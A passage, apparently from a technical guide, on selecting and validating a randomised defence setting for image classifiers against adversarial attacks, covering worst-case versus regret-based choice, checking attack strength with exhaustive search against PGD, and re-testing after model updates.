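The very high setting fails the clean-accuracy floor. Of the other three, the low setting has the best worst case, at 28%, but it scores 15 points less than the medium setting on the current system. The medium setting is never more than three points behind the best permitted one, so it has the smallest maximum regret. If attackers can choose to submit unusual inputs, the operator should plan for the worst case and pick the low setting. If unusual inputs arrive only by chance, the medium setting is the better choice.

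To save computation in the third step, an operator can first use a low-compute attack to rule out some settings. Mendes and colleagues found that settings' results under low-compute forms of adversarial training correlated highly with their results under high-compute forms. This may not hold for low-compute attacks on randomised defences, given the doubts about the Bayesian search described earlier, so the operator should also run the full attack on a few of the settings that were ruled out.

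Another way to check the attack is to test it on a deterministic copy of the defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* proposes exhaustively searching a one- to six-dimensional slice of the possible perturbations and comparing the result with PGD. On a defence known to obscure its gradients, the exhaustive search found 95% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. A large gap between the two means that the attack needs more work before anyone relies on the parameter sweep.

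In the fifth step, an accuracy of 40% on 1,000 new images has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The operator should test an adversarially trained network on the same images, with the same budget and number of tries, and use that network instead if it does better and its clean accuracy is acceptable.

After a model update, it may be enough to test the chosen setting and its two neighbours, and to repeat the full sweep only if any of the three falls below a required minimum or a neighbour outperforms the current choice. Each test has to generate new adversarial examples against the updated model, because old ones may fail only because they were made for a different network, which would make the new system look safer than it is.
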